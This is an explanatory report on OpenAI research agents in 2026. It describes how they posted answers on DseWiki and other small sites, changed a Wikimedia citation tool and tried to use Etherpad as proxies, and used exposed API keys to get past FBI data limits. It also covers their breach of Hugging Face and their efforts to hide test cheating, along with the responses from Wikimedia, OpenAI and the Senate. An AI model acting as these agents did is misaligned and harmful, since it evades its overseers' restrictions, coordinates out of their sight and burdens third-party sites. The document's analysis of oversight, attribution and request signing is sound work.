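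The table combines Willison's chronology of the posts with events at OpenAI. CyberScoop and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took those events from the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | On public wikis | At OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | – | A model in training gets a spreadsheet task, the earliest activity linked to the later breach |
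| 11 May | Agents make test edits on UseModWiki's sandbox page | – |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DseWiki | – |
| Late May | – | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an internal message board |
| 2 June | A DseWiki moderator starts deleting posts | – |
| 16 June | About 13,000 edits follow within a week | – |
| 21 June | Visitors arrive from OpenAI's own network | – |
| 22 June | The edits stop | – |
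| 27 June | – | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits, on a different topic | – |
| 9 July | – | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers |

The busiest week averaged only about 1.3 edits a minute:

13,000 edits ÷ (7 × 24 × 60 minutes) ≈ 1.3

The whole group's average would have been within Wikimedia's limit for a single logged-out visitor, and the load on the servers would have been trivial. But DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, while the agents noticed the deletions and backed up their pages.

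### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names alone are weak evidence, because impostors had also used OpenAI's name at Wikimedia. But an impostor would seem to have little to gain from posting thousands of answers to research questions on a wiki that nobody read.

The network addresses are more informative. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* that 98.5% came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This makes it very unlikely that thousands of unconnected people wrote the posts from home. But many companies besides OpenAI use Azure, so the figure alone can't show whether the posts came from OpenAI or another large Azure customer.

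Abdullahi also mentions traffic from ChatGPT-User, the name under which OpenAI fetches web pages for ChatGPT users. A sender can fake this name too. Even a genuine request shows only that someone fetched a page through ChatGPT, and that person may have had nothing to do with the posts.

The best circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's comes from 21 and 22 June, when visitors using the company's own network in San Francisco browsed the wiki as a person would. The edits stopped the next day. OpenAI staff might well have read posts by someone else's agents that used the company's name, but they could not have switched those agents off. The timing could still be a coincidence, and a few edits followed in July.

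On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and called this the "wiki incident". This established that they were behind the posts on DseWiki, but not that they were behind every similar post that people then found elsewhere.

### More sites

Within hours of the study's release, other people began searching for the same agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to a group called Swarmchasers. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on 10 September that the group had found likely activity on at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the group hadn't traced the activity on most of the sites to any company.

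Reuters reviewed the work of six individuals or groups. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that these counts differed, but that everyone they spoke to had found more than 10 further sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group had reached 23. The lists overlap, so adding them up would count many sites several times. Reuters could not verify each site.

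Investigators mostly looked for text that also appeared on DseWiki, for the same or similar usernames, and for work on the same obscure questions. A long identical string posted in the same weeks is good evidence of a common source, since there was no study yet to copy it from. A shared question is weaker evidence, because people also look up some of the subjects that investigators used, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

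Most of the sites were small. They included two personal websites in Poland, a hobbyists' site about text-editing software, and a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher in Massachusetts set up in 2008. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the wiki received close to 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa question.

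Some of the activity was closer to what crawlers do. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had requested a single news link at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Those requests left queries about crime data in a public log, along with one person's API key (a passcode that lets a program use a service). The agents had collected keys that people had left exposed online and used them to request data from an FBI website on crime.

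The agents evaded the limits on bots for the FBI data, but the data was public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private database. The evasion still matters for tracing, because a site that identifies clients by their keys would have attributed the agents' requests to the keys' owners.

### How a research task led to public posts

OpenAI had not publicly explained the posts by 9 September. Satter and Seetharaman report that the researchers think OpenAI probably gave the agents demanding questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. Reuters compares the agents to students who aren't allowed to talk during an exam, so they write answers on a bathroom stall wall.

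Agents can do this without being told to post. In one common form of training, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training makes whatever the model did in the successful ones more likely. If the score depends only on giving correct answers in time, an answer copied from a wiki counts as much as one the agent found for itself. The score also doesn't fall when other people have to spend hours deleting posts.

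Suppose two agents have the same ten questions, and each has time to look up six. The first posts its six answers to the wiki. The second copies them in a few moments and looks up the other four, so it can answer all ten. This explains why the second agent would read the wiki, but not why the first would post, since it gained nothing by doing so. The first may have expected other agents to share their answers in a later round. Or training may already have made sharing a habit, which every agent running on the same model would have had from the start.

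OpenAI's executives described something similar at a conference in Las Vegas in August. According to Fortune (2026), they said that in May researchers had given models tasks that should have been impossible within the limits of the test environment. The agents responded by leaving files of notes for one another inside OpenAI's systems, so an agent that found a weakness could pass it on.

Fortune (2026) also reported that, according to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, the models behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and plenty of time and computing power to spend on it. An agent that has run out of legitimate approaches but still has time can go on to try illegitimate ones. This finding fits the Hugging Face breach better than DseWiki, where the agents' messages suggest that they were short of time.

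It is less clear how thousands of agents that couldn't contact one another chose the same neglected wiki. Willison suggests that the model learned where to go during training, so later agents started with that knowledge. A reader commenting on the study proposed that each agent searched for a suitable site independently and that DseWiki came up early. The researchers' own search supports this, because a different company's model also led them towards that kind of wiki. Both explanations could be true, since agents might have found the wiki by searching and training might then have reinforced the choice. OpenAI could test this by checking whether the later agents still searched before they posted.

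In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) worries that agents with their own means of communication could more easily develop goals that nobody intended. The DseWiki posts can be explained without such goals, because most of what the agents shared would have helped them get better scores. But their methods were plainly unwelcome to both OpenAI and the wiki. Larsen told Axios that the behaviour was "very obviously against lab intentions".

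Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that responsibility lies with "the people and organizations behind it", not with the agents. The English Wikipedia's bot policy also holds the people behind a bot responsible. That approach had worked reasonably well in March, when TomWikiAssist named its operator, but DseWiki's moderator had only usernames and network addresses from which to identify the operator.

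### What OpenAI knew and when it told others

The visits from OpenAI's network suggest that somebody there saw DseWiki on 21 June, almost 11 weeks before the study appeared. They don't show how widely the incident was known inside the company. Reuters, as Willison quotes it, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before publication and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Its sources said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry, but colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted.

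OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison called this denial quite narrow, and it leaves open whether anyone else resisted investigating. He was also puzzled that a company would try to hide something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites.

In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI gave another reason for its silence. It had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it had compromised both companies' systems, but saw the wiki posts as another case of behaviour already described in its research. OpenAI conceded that the distinction between research questions and security incidents was becoming harder to maintain.

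Larsen thought OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately. The company's reasoning explains why it issued no security notice, but not why nobody told the people who ran the wikis. On 9 September Leitner said OpenAI had still not contacted him. The company could have emailed him without deciding whether the posts were research or a security matter.

OpenAI promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting misalignment during training, testing and public use, including cases that don't resemble a security breach. It had also tightened the controls on its research systems after the Hugging Face breach, accepting that this would slow research. tbreak also mentions a pause in training. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes stricter network access, regular automated security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a central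 process for responding to incidents.

### Notices to more than 100 organisations

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of that organisation's services, and it prefers to notify in doubtful cases. OpenAI says a notice doesn't mean that a model saw private information or compromised a system.

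OpenAI sorts the cases into five groups. Four involve unauthorised access, such as getting past access controls or using exposed credentials. The fifth is "agent spam", OpenAI's term for agents posting on third-party websites. Universities and government agencies are among those affected, partly because research agents look for authoritative sources.

OpenAI has described the Australian case in the most detail. In June its agents accessed the websites of four public bodies in unauthorised ways. One task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August and notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. It says the agents saw no individual patient, medical or crime records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first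 known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it handled the response.

OpenAI expected to find more cases, so more notices were likely. It was working backwards, month by month, through about 50 petabytes of records, using some 7,000 processors at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. At that rate, about 17 days of searching would cost as much as Wikimedia Enterprise earned in the year to June 2025. After the first month, OpenAI had found no other breach on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

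The criteria leave out most of what Wikimedia complained about in 2025. A crawler that copies millions of pages and raises a site's costs would not lead to a notice unless it also bypassed a control or affected the service. Unwanted edits and traffic that contributes to an outage could both qualify, and Wikimedia reported signs of both on 5 October.

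## 5 October 2026: what Wikimedia said OpenAI's agents did

Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, published its findings on 5 October under the title "OpenAI 'rogue' agent activities found on Wikimedia projects". The Foundation named OpenAI, whereas its April 2025 complaint about crawlers had named no company. Deckelmann described the agents as ones the Foundation believes OpenAI operated.

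Her team began investigating after reading reports of similar behaviour elsewhere, according to *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the team concentrated on OpenAI's agents, so the results don't show whether other companies' agents did the same things.

Some of the findings come straight from Wikimedia's records. Others are conclusions about who was responsible and what they wanted.

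| Activity | What the Foundation found | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to wikis | Test edits, almost all on sandbox pages, without approval | OpenAI's agents made them |
| Citation tool | A few changes to its configuration | The agents wanted to use it as a proxy |
| Etherpad, a note-taking tool | Failed attempts to fetch data from other sites, and notes about tasks | OpenAI's agents made the attempts and "likely" wrote the notes |
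| Automated reading | Millions of API requests, millions of crawled pages and hundreds of thousands of Wikidata queries | The traffic may have contributed to the May outage |

### Edits on sandbox pages

Deckelmann wrote that almost all the edits were tests on sandbox pages, and that none appeared on pages that general readers see. A sandbox page is a wiki page where people can practise editing without changing an article.

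Some of the coverage got this wrong. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* described the sandbox pages as separate wikis closed to the public. The word "sandbox" may have caused the mistake, because it can also mean a restricted computing environment. Anyone can open a sandbox page, but few readers have a reason to. Миронов (2026), in *OpenAI прокомментировала инцидент с "Википедией"*, wrote that the agents had edited articles. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, wrote that the agents' edits "were not published", which could suggest that they never went through, although the agents did save them on pages where most people wouldn't look.

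Deckelmann complained that nobody had sought the community's approval for any of the edits. Test edits in a sandbox do little harm, and the English Wikipedia's bot policy lets operators make a small number of them without approval while testing a bot. But that exception covers people preparing a bot for Wikipedia, and there is no sign that OpenAI was doing that.

The tests may still matter because an agent can learn from them whether it can write to a site. On 11 May agents made test edits on UseModWiki's sandbox page, and 13 days later the mass posting on DseWiki began. The Foundation found no such message board on its own wikis, possibly because volunteers watch changes to Wikipedia as they happen, whereas hardly anyone was still using DseWiki.

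The Foundation published a list of the edits in a file dated 4 October. Wikis keep a public history of each page, so outsiders can look up a listed edit and see what it changed and when. OpenAI can also search its own records for the same text. Outsiders can't check the traffic figures this way, because those come from server logs that the Foundation keeps private. The edits are therefore the easiest part of the statement to verify, although the list alone can't prove who operated the agents.

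### The citation tool

A few of the edits were more serious because they changed the configuration of a tool that helps editors write citations. Deckelmann called these edits "potentially malicious". The Foundation believes the agents were trying to use the tool as a proxy to fetch data from other websites.

An editor gives a citation tool of this kind the address of a source, such as a newspaper article. The tool's server requests the page, finds the headline, author and date, and returns a finished reference. The newspaper's logs record the request as coming from the tool's server, not from the editor.

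Any tool that fetches pages on request can therefore help a program that can't reach a page directly. Suppose an agent needs a figure from a government website, but its operator lets it open only a few sites, including Wikipedia. The agent could give the government page's address to the citation tool, whose server isn't limited to those sites. This might also work if the government website blocks requests from large cloud providers but accepts them from Wikimedia.

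But a citation tool normally returns only a few details about a page, and the figure would not be among them. This may be why the agents changed the configuration instead of just using the tool. For instance, if the settings determine which part of the page counts as the headline, someone could change them to select a table in the main text, and the tool would return the figure as the title. The agents' edits may have worked differently.

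Press reports of the statement don't make clear whether the tool ever fetched anything for the agents. Deckelmann described only the attempts on Etherpad as unsuccessful.

If such a scheme worked, other websites might block Wikimedia's servers, and editors would lose the tool. A fetching tool's server may also be able to reach internal machines that are closed to the public, so attackers often try to control the addresses it requests, and careful operators restrict those addresses. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. OpenAI said its own investigation had found none so far, according to Миронов.

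### Etherpad and the agents' notes

Etherpad is a program that lets several people write notes together in a browser. The Foundation runs a public copy for its community. Deckelmann wrote that agents had tried and failed to compromise it and to fetch data from other websites through it.

Etherpad isn't made for fetching web pages, so the agents would have needed a flaw or an overlooked feature to use it that way. Programs that import or convert documents are a common target because they sometimes load a picture from an address given in the document, and an attacker can try putting another page's address there.

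OpenAI's agents tried to misuse Etherpad, which is attempted hacking in the ordinary sense. Erard (2026) headlined it as an attempt to hack Wikipedia (*Agentes rebeldes de OpenAI intentaron hackear Wikipedia*), and Schurter (2026) as an attack on Wikipedia (*KI-Agenten von OpenAI attackierten Wikipedia*). Both headlines overstate the target, because Etherpad is separate from the encyclopedia and trying to misuse it doesn't threaten the articles.

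The attempts fit what OpenAI said in July, that its models had used public websites to store text and take screenshots. In both cases the agents appear to have used other people's services as extra tools for their tasks.

Other agents used Etherpad for its normal purpose, taking notes about their tasks. Deckelmann wrote that OpenAI "likely" operated these agents too, and that the notes "did not appear to turn into coordination". A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task may save notes for itself. These notes lead to coordination only if another agent finds and acts on them, as happened on DseWiki.

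TechSpot suggested that the agents had tried to coordinate through Wikimedia's wikis, but the Foundation found no evidence of coordination anywhere on its systems. This doesn't rule out coordination, because an agent can read a note without replying. To check for that, investigators would need to see which agents had opened each page of notes.

### Millions of requests

The rest of the activity was automated reading. The agents sent millions of requests to Wikimedia's public APIs and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service.

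The first two figures are small by Wikimedia's standards. Its servers usually receive more than 130,000 requests a second, so even 50 million requests would equal less than seven minutes of normal traffic:

50,000,000 ÷ 130,000 ≈ 385 seconds

If none of those 50 million requests could be answered from a cache, each would put roughly ten times as much load on the core data centres as an average request. Together they would add about as much work there as a little over an hour of normal traffic. Bots viewed more than 88 billion pages in 2025, and 50 million is less than 0.1% of that.

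OpenAI's agents can therefore have caused only a small part of the costs that Deckelmann described. She wrote that the Foundation was "already paying for costs that come with the increased activity" and repeated its figure of a 50% rise in bandwidth. That figure dates from April 2025 and reflects the crawler traffic that these agents later added to.

The investigation also took staff time, which was a more direct burden. Deckelmann said she was concerned about the "difficulty and effort" of investigating the activity and tracing it to an operator.

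The Wikidata queries are harder to dismiss, because each can use far more computing power than a page view, and the query service has far less capacity than the system that serves articles.

### How the Foundation traced the agents

Novaknown reports that the Foundation relied on its own investigation and on research by METR, Transluce and "Ruby Hack". METR had examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face breach. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI systems behave. "Ruby Hack" probably refers to research on a hack of RubyGems, a public collection of code for the programming language Ruby. Muncaster's article links to a report on OpenAI's agents and RubyGems as an example of what prompted the Foundation to investigate.

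Outside research helps because a website's own records rarely show who operates an agent. Once researchers have tied certain agents to OpenAI, other sites can look for the same network addresses, account names and tasks. One account on DseWiki was called "OAIResearchMar26", according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Finding the same name on another wiki in the same weeks, or notes there about the same obscure question, would strongly suggest a common source.

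This kind of comparison works best for the edits and the Etherpad notes, because they contain text. Wikidata queries do too, and a long query on an unusual subject can be distinctive. An ordinary page request offers much less: the page's address, the sender's network address and a user agent string. The string is unreliable because so many impostors had used OpenAI's name at Wikimedia. The network address helps less if the agents shared a cloud service with other customers, as they did on DseWiki.

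The Foundation may also have repeated mistakes in the research it used. If outside investigators had wrongly attributed a group of addresses to OpenAI, the Foundation would have made the same error when it searched Wikimedia's logs for those addresses. OpenAI could correct this, since it has records of what its agents did. In its first replies, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed that the agents were its own.

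### The link to the May outage

Deckelmann wrote that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to the partial outage of the query service. Some coverage went further. Reuters, in a report carried by Business Standard, said the agents' activity seemed to have triggered the disruption. TechSpot compared the activity to a DDoS attack, in which many machines flood a site with requests, and wrote that the activity had "likely disrupted the servers in May".

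TechSpot also wrote that the Foundation began its investigation because of the outage, but according to Muncaster, reports about agents on other sites prompted it. Wikimedia's staff searched for OpenAI's agents and found that the agents had sent a lot of queries to a service that had failed in May. They did not get there by tracing the scraper they had blocked in May back to OpenAI.

The type of traffic makes a link plausible. An agent researching a question can write a new query each time, so caches help little. It may also write very inefficient queries. If one times out, the agent may try several other versions, which adds load when the service is already under strain.

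Whether the number of queries was large enough depends on when the agents sent them and how long each one took. As an illustration, suppose there were 300,000. The average number running at any moment is the number sent per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. The outage lasted 340,800 seconds, so if the agents sent all the queries during it and each took 30 seconds:

(300,000 ÷ 340,800) × 30 ≈ 26

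The table compares this with three other possibilities.

| When the agents sent the queries | Average running at once, at 0.1 seconds each | Average running at once, at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly during the outage | 0.09 | 26 |
| Evenly over six months | 0.002 | 0.6 |

Twenty-six slow queries running day and night could seriously burden a struggling database. In the other three cases, the agents would hardly have mattered unless they sent many of the queries in short bursts. Six months is a realistic alternative because Greig mentions separate research that found OpenAI's agents had scraped data from more than 50 organisations' websites over six months earlier in the year.

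The known dates do not settle the matter. The outage began on 7 May, one day before the earliest activity that OpenAI has linked to the Hugging Face breach and four days before the first known test edits on UseModWiki. But agents could easily have been reading Wikidata before they started writing on other sites.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the agents were the main cause. On the first day of the May outage, engineers identified "a pool of scrapers", according to Wikimedia Phabricator, so more than one source was involved. Their records don't name an operator. Heavy use had also strained the service in November, January and April, and a fault in Wikimedia's throttle made the May outage worse by blocking updates.

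The scraper engineers found on 11 May is the most obvious candidate for a link with OpenAI, because the timeout rate returned to normal once they blocked it. Novaknown notes that the Foundation has not said whether it belonged to OpenAI. If OpenAI's agents had sent 300,000 queries during the outage, about 2,300 would have appeared in the one-in-128 sample that missed this scraper. The engineers might well have noticed that many and limited the agents on the Friday, in which case the scraper they missed was somebody else's. But they could have overlooked the queries if the agents had used many addresses.

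"Contributed" can also mean very little, since every query during those four days used some of the service's capacity. It matters more whether the service would have failed without the agents. Suppose it could handle 100 units of work and demand had reached 130. If OpenAI's agents accounted for 10 of those units, the service would still have been overloaded without them. If they accounted for 40, demand without them would have been 90, and the service probably wouldn't have failed.

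Wikimedia's engineers could answer most of this from their query logs. They would first compare the queries they attribute to OpenAI with the rule they wrote on 11 May to block the last scraper. If the rule matches those queries and few others, the agents were probably that scraper. They would then add up the processing time of the agents' queries for each hour from 7 to 11 May and compare it with the total for all queries and with the number of timeouts. They could also check whether the agents had sent as many queries in other weeks without causing trouble.

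OpenAI's records could confirm who sent the queries. If they contained the same long, unusual queries at the same times as Wikimedia's logs, there would be little doubt that the queries came from OpenAI.

The Foundation may no longer have the detailed logs, because its data retention guidelines generally require it to delete or anonymise visitors' network addresses within 90 days. For the outage, that period ended in early August, almost a month before the DseWiki study appeared. If the engineers kept the detailed logs for their incident investigation, they can still make the comparison. Otherwise, OpenAI may have the best remaining evidence.

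### Wikimedia's demands and OpenAI's reply

Deckelmann wrote that OpenAI must acknowledge its responsibility to monitor its agents and prevent them from causing harm. She argued that AI companies were doing too little to secure their systems and that the burden was "falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations". At a minimum, she wanted nonprofit website owners to be able to identify companies' AI systems easily and choose how those systems interact with their services.

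If the agents had reliably labelled their requests, engineers could have measured their share of the load in May and limited them if necessary. Labels would have been less useful against the attempts to create a proxy, because a proxy makes a request appear to come from someone else. To prevent those attempts, OpenAI would have had to control what its agents could do.

Deckelmann also worried that agents might later exploit security flaws in Wikipedia or make misleading edits on a large scale, leaving volunteers and the Foundation's security staff to find and undo the damage. The investigation didn't find that either had happened. This case better supports her concern about smaller websites, because the Foundation found the work difficult even with security staff and detailed logs. A hobbyist who runs a wiki may not even recognise such activity.

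Jamie Beckland of APIContext, a company that monitors APIs, told Muncaster that the findings pointed to a "serious failure of safety controls". Beckland also said every organisation with a public service now needs to be able to recognise agents and block them when necessary. That may be sensible advice, but it leaves website owners with the work that Deckelmann thinks AI companies should do. Bri Frost of Cloud Range, a cybersecurity training company, blamed inexperienced users who give agents open-ended tasks. That explanation is less convincing here, because the Foundation believes the company that built the agents was also operating them.

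OpenAI didn't respond to Greig's request for comment, but its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that the company appreciated the Foundation's "detailed findings". He said OpenAI was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity and would continue to share relevant information.

On 7 October OpenAI gave a more specific answer to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, saying that its ongoing investigation had not established that its activity affected Wikimedia's operations in May (*OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia*, 2026). This does not contradict Deckelmann, who had said only that the traffic may have contributed. Neither side had published evidence that would settle the question.

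According to Novaknown, the Foundation had not said by then whether OpenAI had ever notified it about the agents. Some of the activity appears to meet OpenAI's criteria for sending a notice, but when Deckelmann published her statement, the company was still working backwards through its records and might not have reached May.

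## October to December 2026: who must identify agents and pay for their damage

In October, Selena Deckelmann demanded that, at a minimum, nonprofit website owners be able to identify AI systems easily and choose how those systems interact with their services. Identifying them is difficult because anyone can fake a user agent string and thousands of companies rent network addresses from the same cloud providers. One proposed solution is for agents to add a digital signature to every request they send.

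*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how this would work. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works for Google. Their draft is part of Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that heard Wikimedia's presentation on bots in July 2025.

### How a signed request works

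Signing uses a pair of linked keys. The private key creates signatures and the public key can only check them, so an operator can publish the public key without letting anyone else sign in its name.

1. The operator keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own website.
2. The agent's software takes some details of each request, such as the name of the site it is contacting, adds an expiry time and signs them with the private key. It sends the signature along with the location of the key file.
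3. The site downloads the key file, or uses a recent copy, and checks the signature. The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed those exact details.
4. The site then applies its own rules. It can allow, limit or block everything signed with that operator's keys, whichever network address it comes from.

If the operator's server is down, a site may be unable to get the key. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat a request received in that case as unconfirmed rather than forged.

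In August 2025 Willison examined a request from ChatGPT's agent. The request's user agent string named the Chrome browser, but it also carried a signature that pointed to ChatGPT's keys. The signature covered the name of the site, the page and the type of request, and it expired after an hour.

Anyone who sees a signed request can copy it and resend it until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare recommends about a minute, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*. They also allow a signature that covers only the site's name, so a copy would work for any page there until it expired.

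An agent's signature doesn't have to cover the text it submits, which is a weakness for editing. To tie an agent to the exact words of an edit, its software would have to compute a short code from the text and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only retrieves content.

### Who signs already

By early September 2026 the IETF's working group had adopted Meunier and Major's draft, but it was not yet a standard. The group had planned to send its specifications for final review by 30 April, so the work was at least four months late.

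Several companies started using signatures without waiting. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* states that this browser signs its requests. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which host or protect websites, check the signatures automatically. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that this agent signs every request.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to sign these requests, because an agent can't shop for a customer if shops block it. On the help page, OpenAI explains how sites can let the browser through their defences and encourages them to let it log in and check out. A company has less reason to sign a crawler's requests if the likely result is a lower rate limit.

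The help page covers only the Cloud browser. It doesn't mention OpenAI's crawlers or the agents that OpenAI runs in training and tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a test, not a product. ChatGPT's signatures therefore meet only part of Deckelmann's demand.

### What signatures would have changed for Wikimedia

Signatures would have helped most with the Wikidata Query Service. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's agents sent 300,000 queries from 3,000 addresses during the outage in May. Each address would have sent about one query an hour, far too few to reach a per-address limit. A per-signer limit would have applied to all 300,000 together.

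Signatures would also have shown which of Microsoft's cloud customers sent the posts on DseWiki, the German programmers' wiki. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a "card" on which operators publish their contact details and keys. With such a card, the wiki's host would have known whom to email.

The citation tool is harder to protect. Wikimedia could block signed agents from using it, but the requests the tool sends to other websites would not carry the agent's signature.

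All this assumes that OpenAI would have signed its research agents' requests. If each agent had to add its own signature, it could leave it out to go unnoticed, whereas it couldn't avoid a signature that OpenAI added to all traffic leaving its network unless it found another way out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did get out of their restricted environment, and eSecurity Planet reports that some posts on DseWiki discussed Tor, a network that hides where requests come from. But most of the DseWiki posts seem to have gone through the web access that OpenAI had given the agents for reading, so signing traffic as it left the network would probably have covered them.

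A signature also doesn't restrain an agent. Meunier and Major point out that it doesn't show that the agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing. An operator can abandon one identity and set up another. If OpenAI's agents had signed their test edits, Wikimedia could have blocked them sooner, but only OpenAI could have stopped them from attempting the edits.

Signatures would also not immediately solve the problem of impostors. If OpenAI signs only some of its traffic, an unsigned request in its name could be genuine or fake. Wikimedia could safely reject such requests only if OpenAI promised to sign everything.

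Deckelmann also demanded that sites be able to choose how AI systems interact with them, which depends on how specifically operators label their traffic. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys for agents that an operator wants to keep distinct. If OpenAI gave its research agents their own keys, Wikimedia could block them and still let ChatGPT look up articles for readers. It couldn't do this if all of OpenAI's agents shared one key.

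### Small operators and anonymous readers

If signatures become common, sites may start to block unsigned requests. People's browsers don't sign their requests, and readers with unusual software can already look like bots, as some users of the Dillo browser may have found in April. Meunier and Major argue that a missing signature proves nothing about the sender and gives a site no grounds for treating a request differently. Their reasoning is sound, but they leave the decision to each site, and an engineer whose service is failing may well block unsigned requests and correct any mistakes later.

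They also warn against giving keys to individuals, because sites could use a key to track its owner. Their scheme is meant for bots that want to be recognised, so it doesn't help someone who runs a harmless script and prefers to stay anonymous.

Publishing a key file is more work for the owner of a small bot than writing a name in a user agent string, but Meunier and Major argue that it is much easier than the other reliable method, buying a dedicated block of network addresses. A published key could have helped AcgServiceBot, the well-labelled bot that Wikimedia blocked by mistake in January. Engineers could have put the key on a list of exceptions without worrying that a scraper would use the bot's name, though they would have needed to draw up the list before the emergency.

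Small websites must either check the signatures themselves or leave this to a company such as Cloudflare, which is convenient but makes them more dependent on that company. A site that does its own checking has to download the key file from an address that the visitor supplies, so an attacker could supply the address of a private machine inside the site's network. The same weakness makes citation tools attractive to attackers. Meunier and Major recommend refusing private addresses and limiting the file's size and the time spent fetching it. A hobbyist whose wiki runs on 25-year-old software is unlikely to add these protections.

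### Wikimedia's place in setting standards

Engineers at Cloudflare, Google and Amazon wrote these drafts, so the sites that agents visit may not be well represented. At the IETF, at least, the working group's mailing list is public and Wikimedia has already presented its problems.

The Agentic AI Foundation is a more closed group. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block announced it in December 2025, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Bloomberg and Cloudflare joined them. It looks after three sets of shared tools for AI agents. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to connect to data and services.

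*Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* (Alek Tarkowski, Open Future, 2025) argues that none of the foundation's founding members represented freely shared knowledge, although AI developers rely heavily on Wikipedia. Tarkowski wrote that MCP is an open standard, but that Anthropic designed it to remove obstacles for agents, and the people who supply the data are supposed to adopt it. He wanted the Wikimedia movement, including its volunteers, to press for fairness and for a system that its sources can afford to sustain. He suggested starting with how AI products credit their sources.

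The events of 2026 support part of his case. Wikimedia has experience with uncached requests, overloaded databases and volunteers who have to review automated edits, and a group of AI companies might easily overlook these problems. It could, for instance, ask that agents slow down when a server reports that it is overloaded.

But Wikimedia would have limited influence with one seat among eight or more companies, and its membership might make the rules look more widely accepted than they are. A better MCP also wouldn't control agents that don't use it, such as those on DseWiki, which sent web requests to an old wiki. Wikimedia would gain more from a binding promise by OpenAI to sign its agents' traffic than from a vote on MCP.

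Deckelmann wrote that "the open web is a public good", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, and urged people not to let such behaviour become the "new normal". Bryan Jacobs, whose agent Wikipedia banned in March, had earlier predicted that it would become the "new normal".

### What OpenAI pays for and what it doesn't

OpenAI pays more than $500,000 a day to search its own records, which would come to at least $182 million over a full year. The Wikimedia Foundation's total revenue for the year to June 2025 was about $208 million, judging by Wikimedia Enterprise's $8.3 million, which was 4% of it. The search has continued to find cases. OpenAI notified the government of New South Wales that OpenAI agents had accessed one of the state's websites, the sixth Australian government site covered by such a notice.

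Only OpenAI can do this work, because nobody else has the records. But an organisation that receives a notice still has to search its own logs, repair any damage and explain the incident to its users, all without reimbursement. Wikimedia also had to spend staff time on its own investigation.

### The Senate hearing and the bills

On 30 September, five days before Deckelmann's statement, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, as saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

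Chris Painter, the president of METR, which had investigated the breach, told the senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. They then spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their tests.

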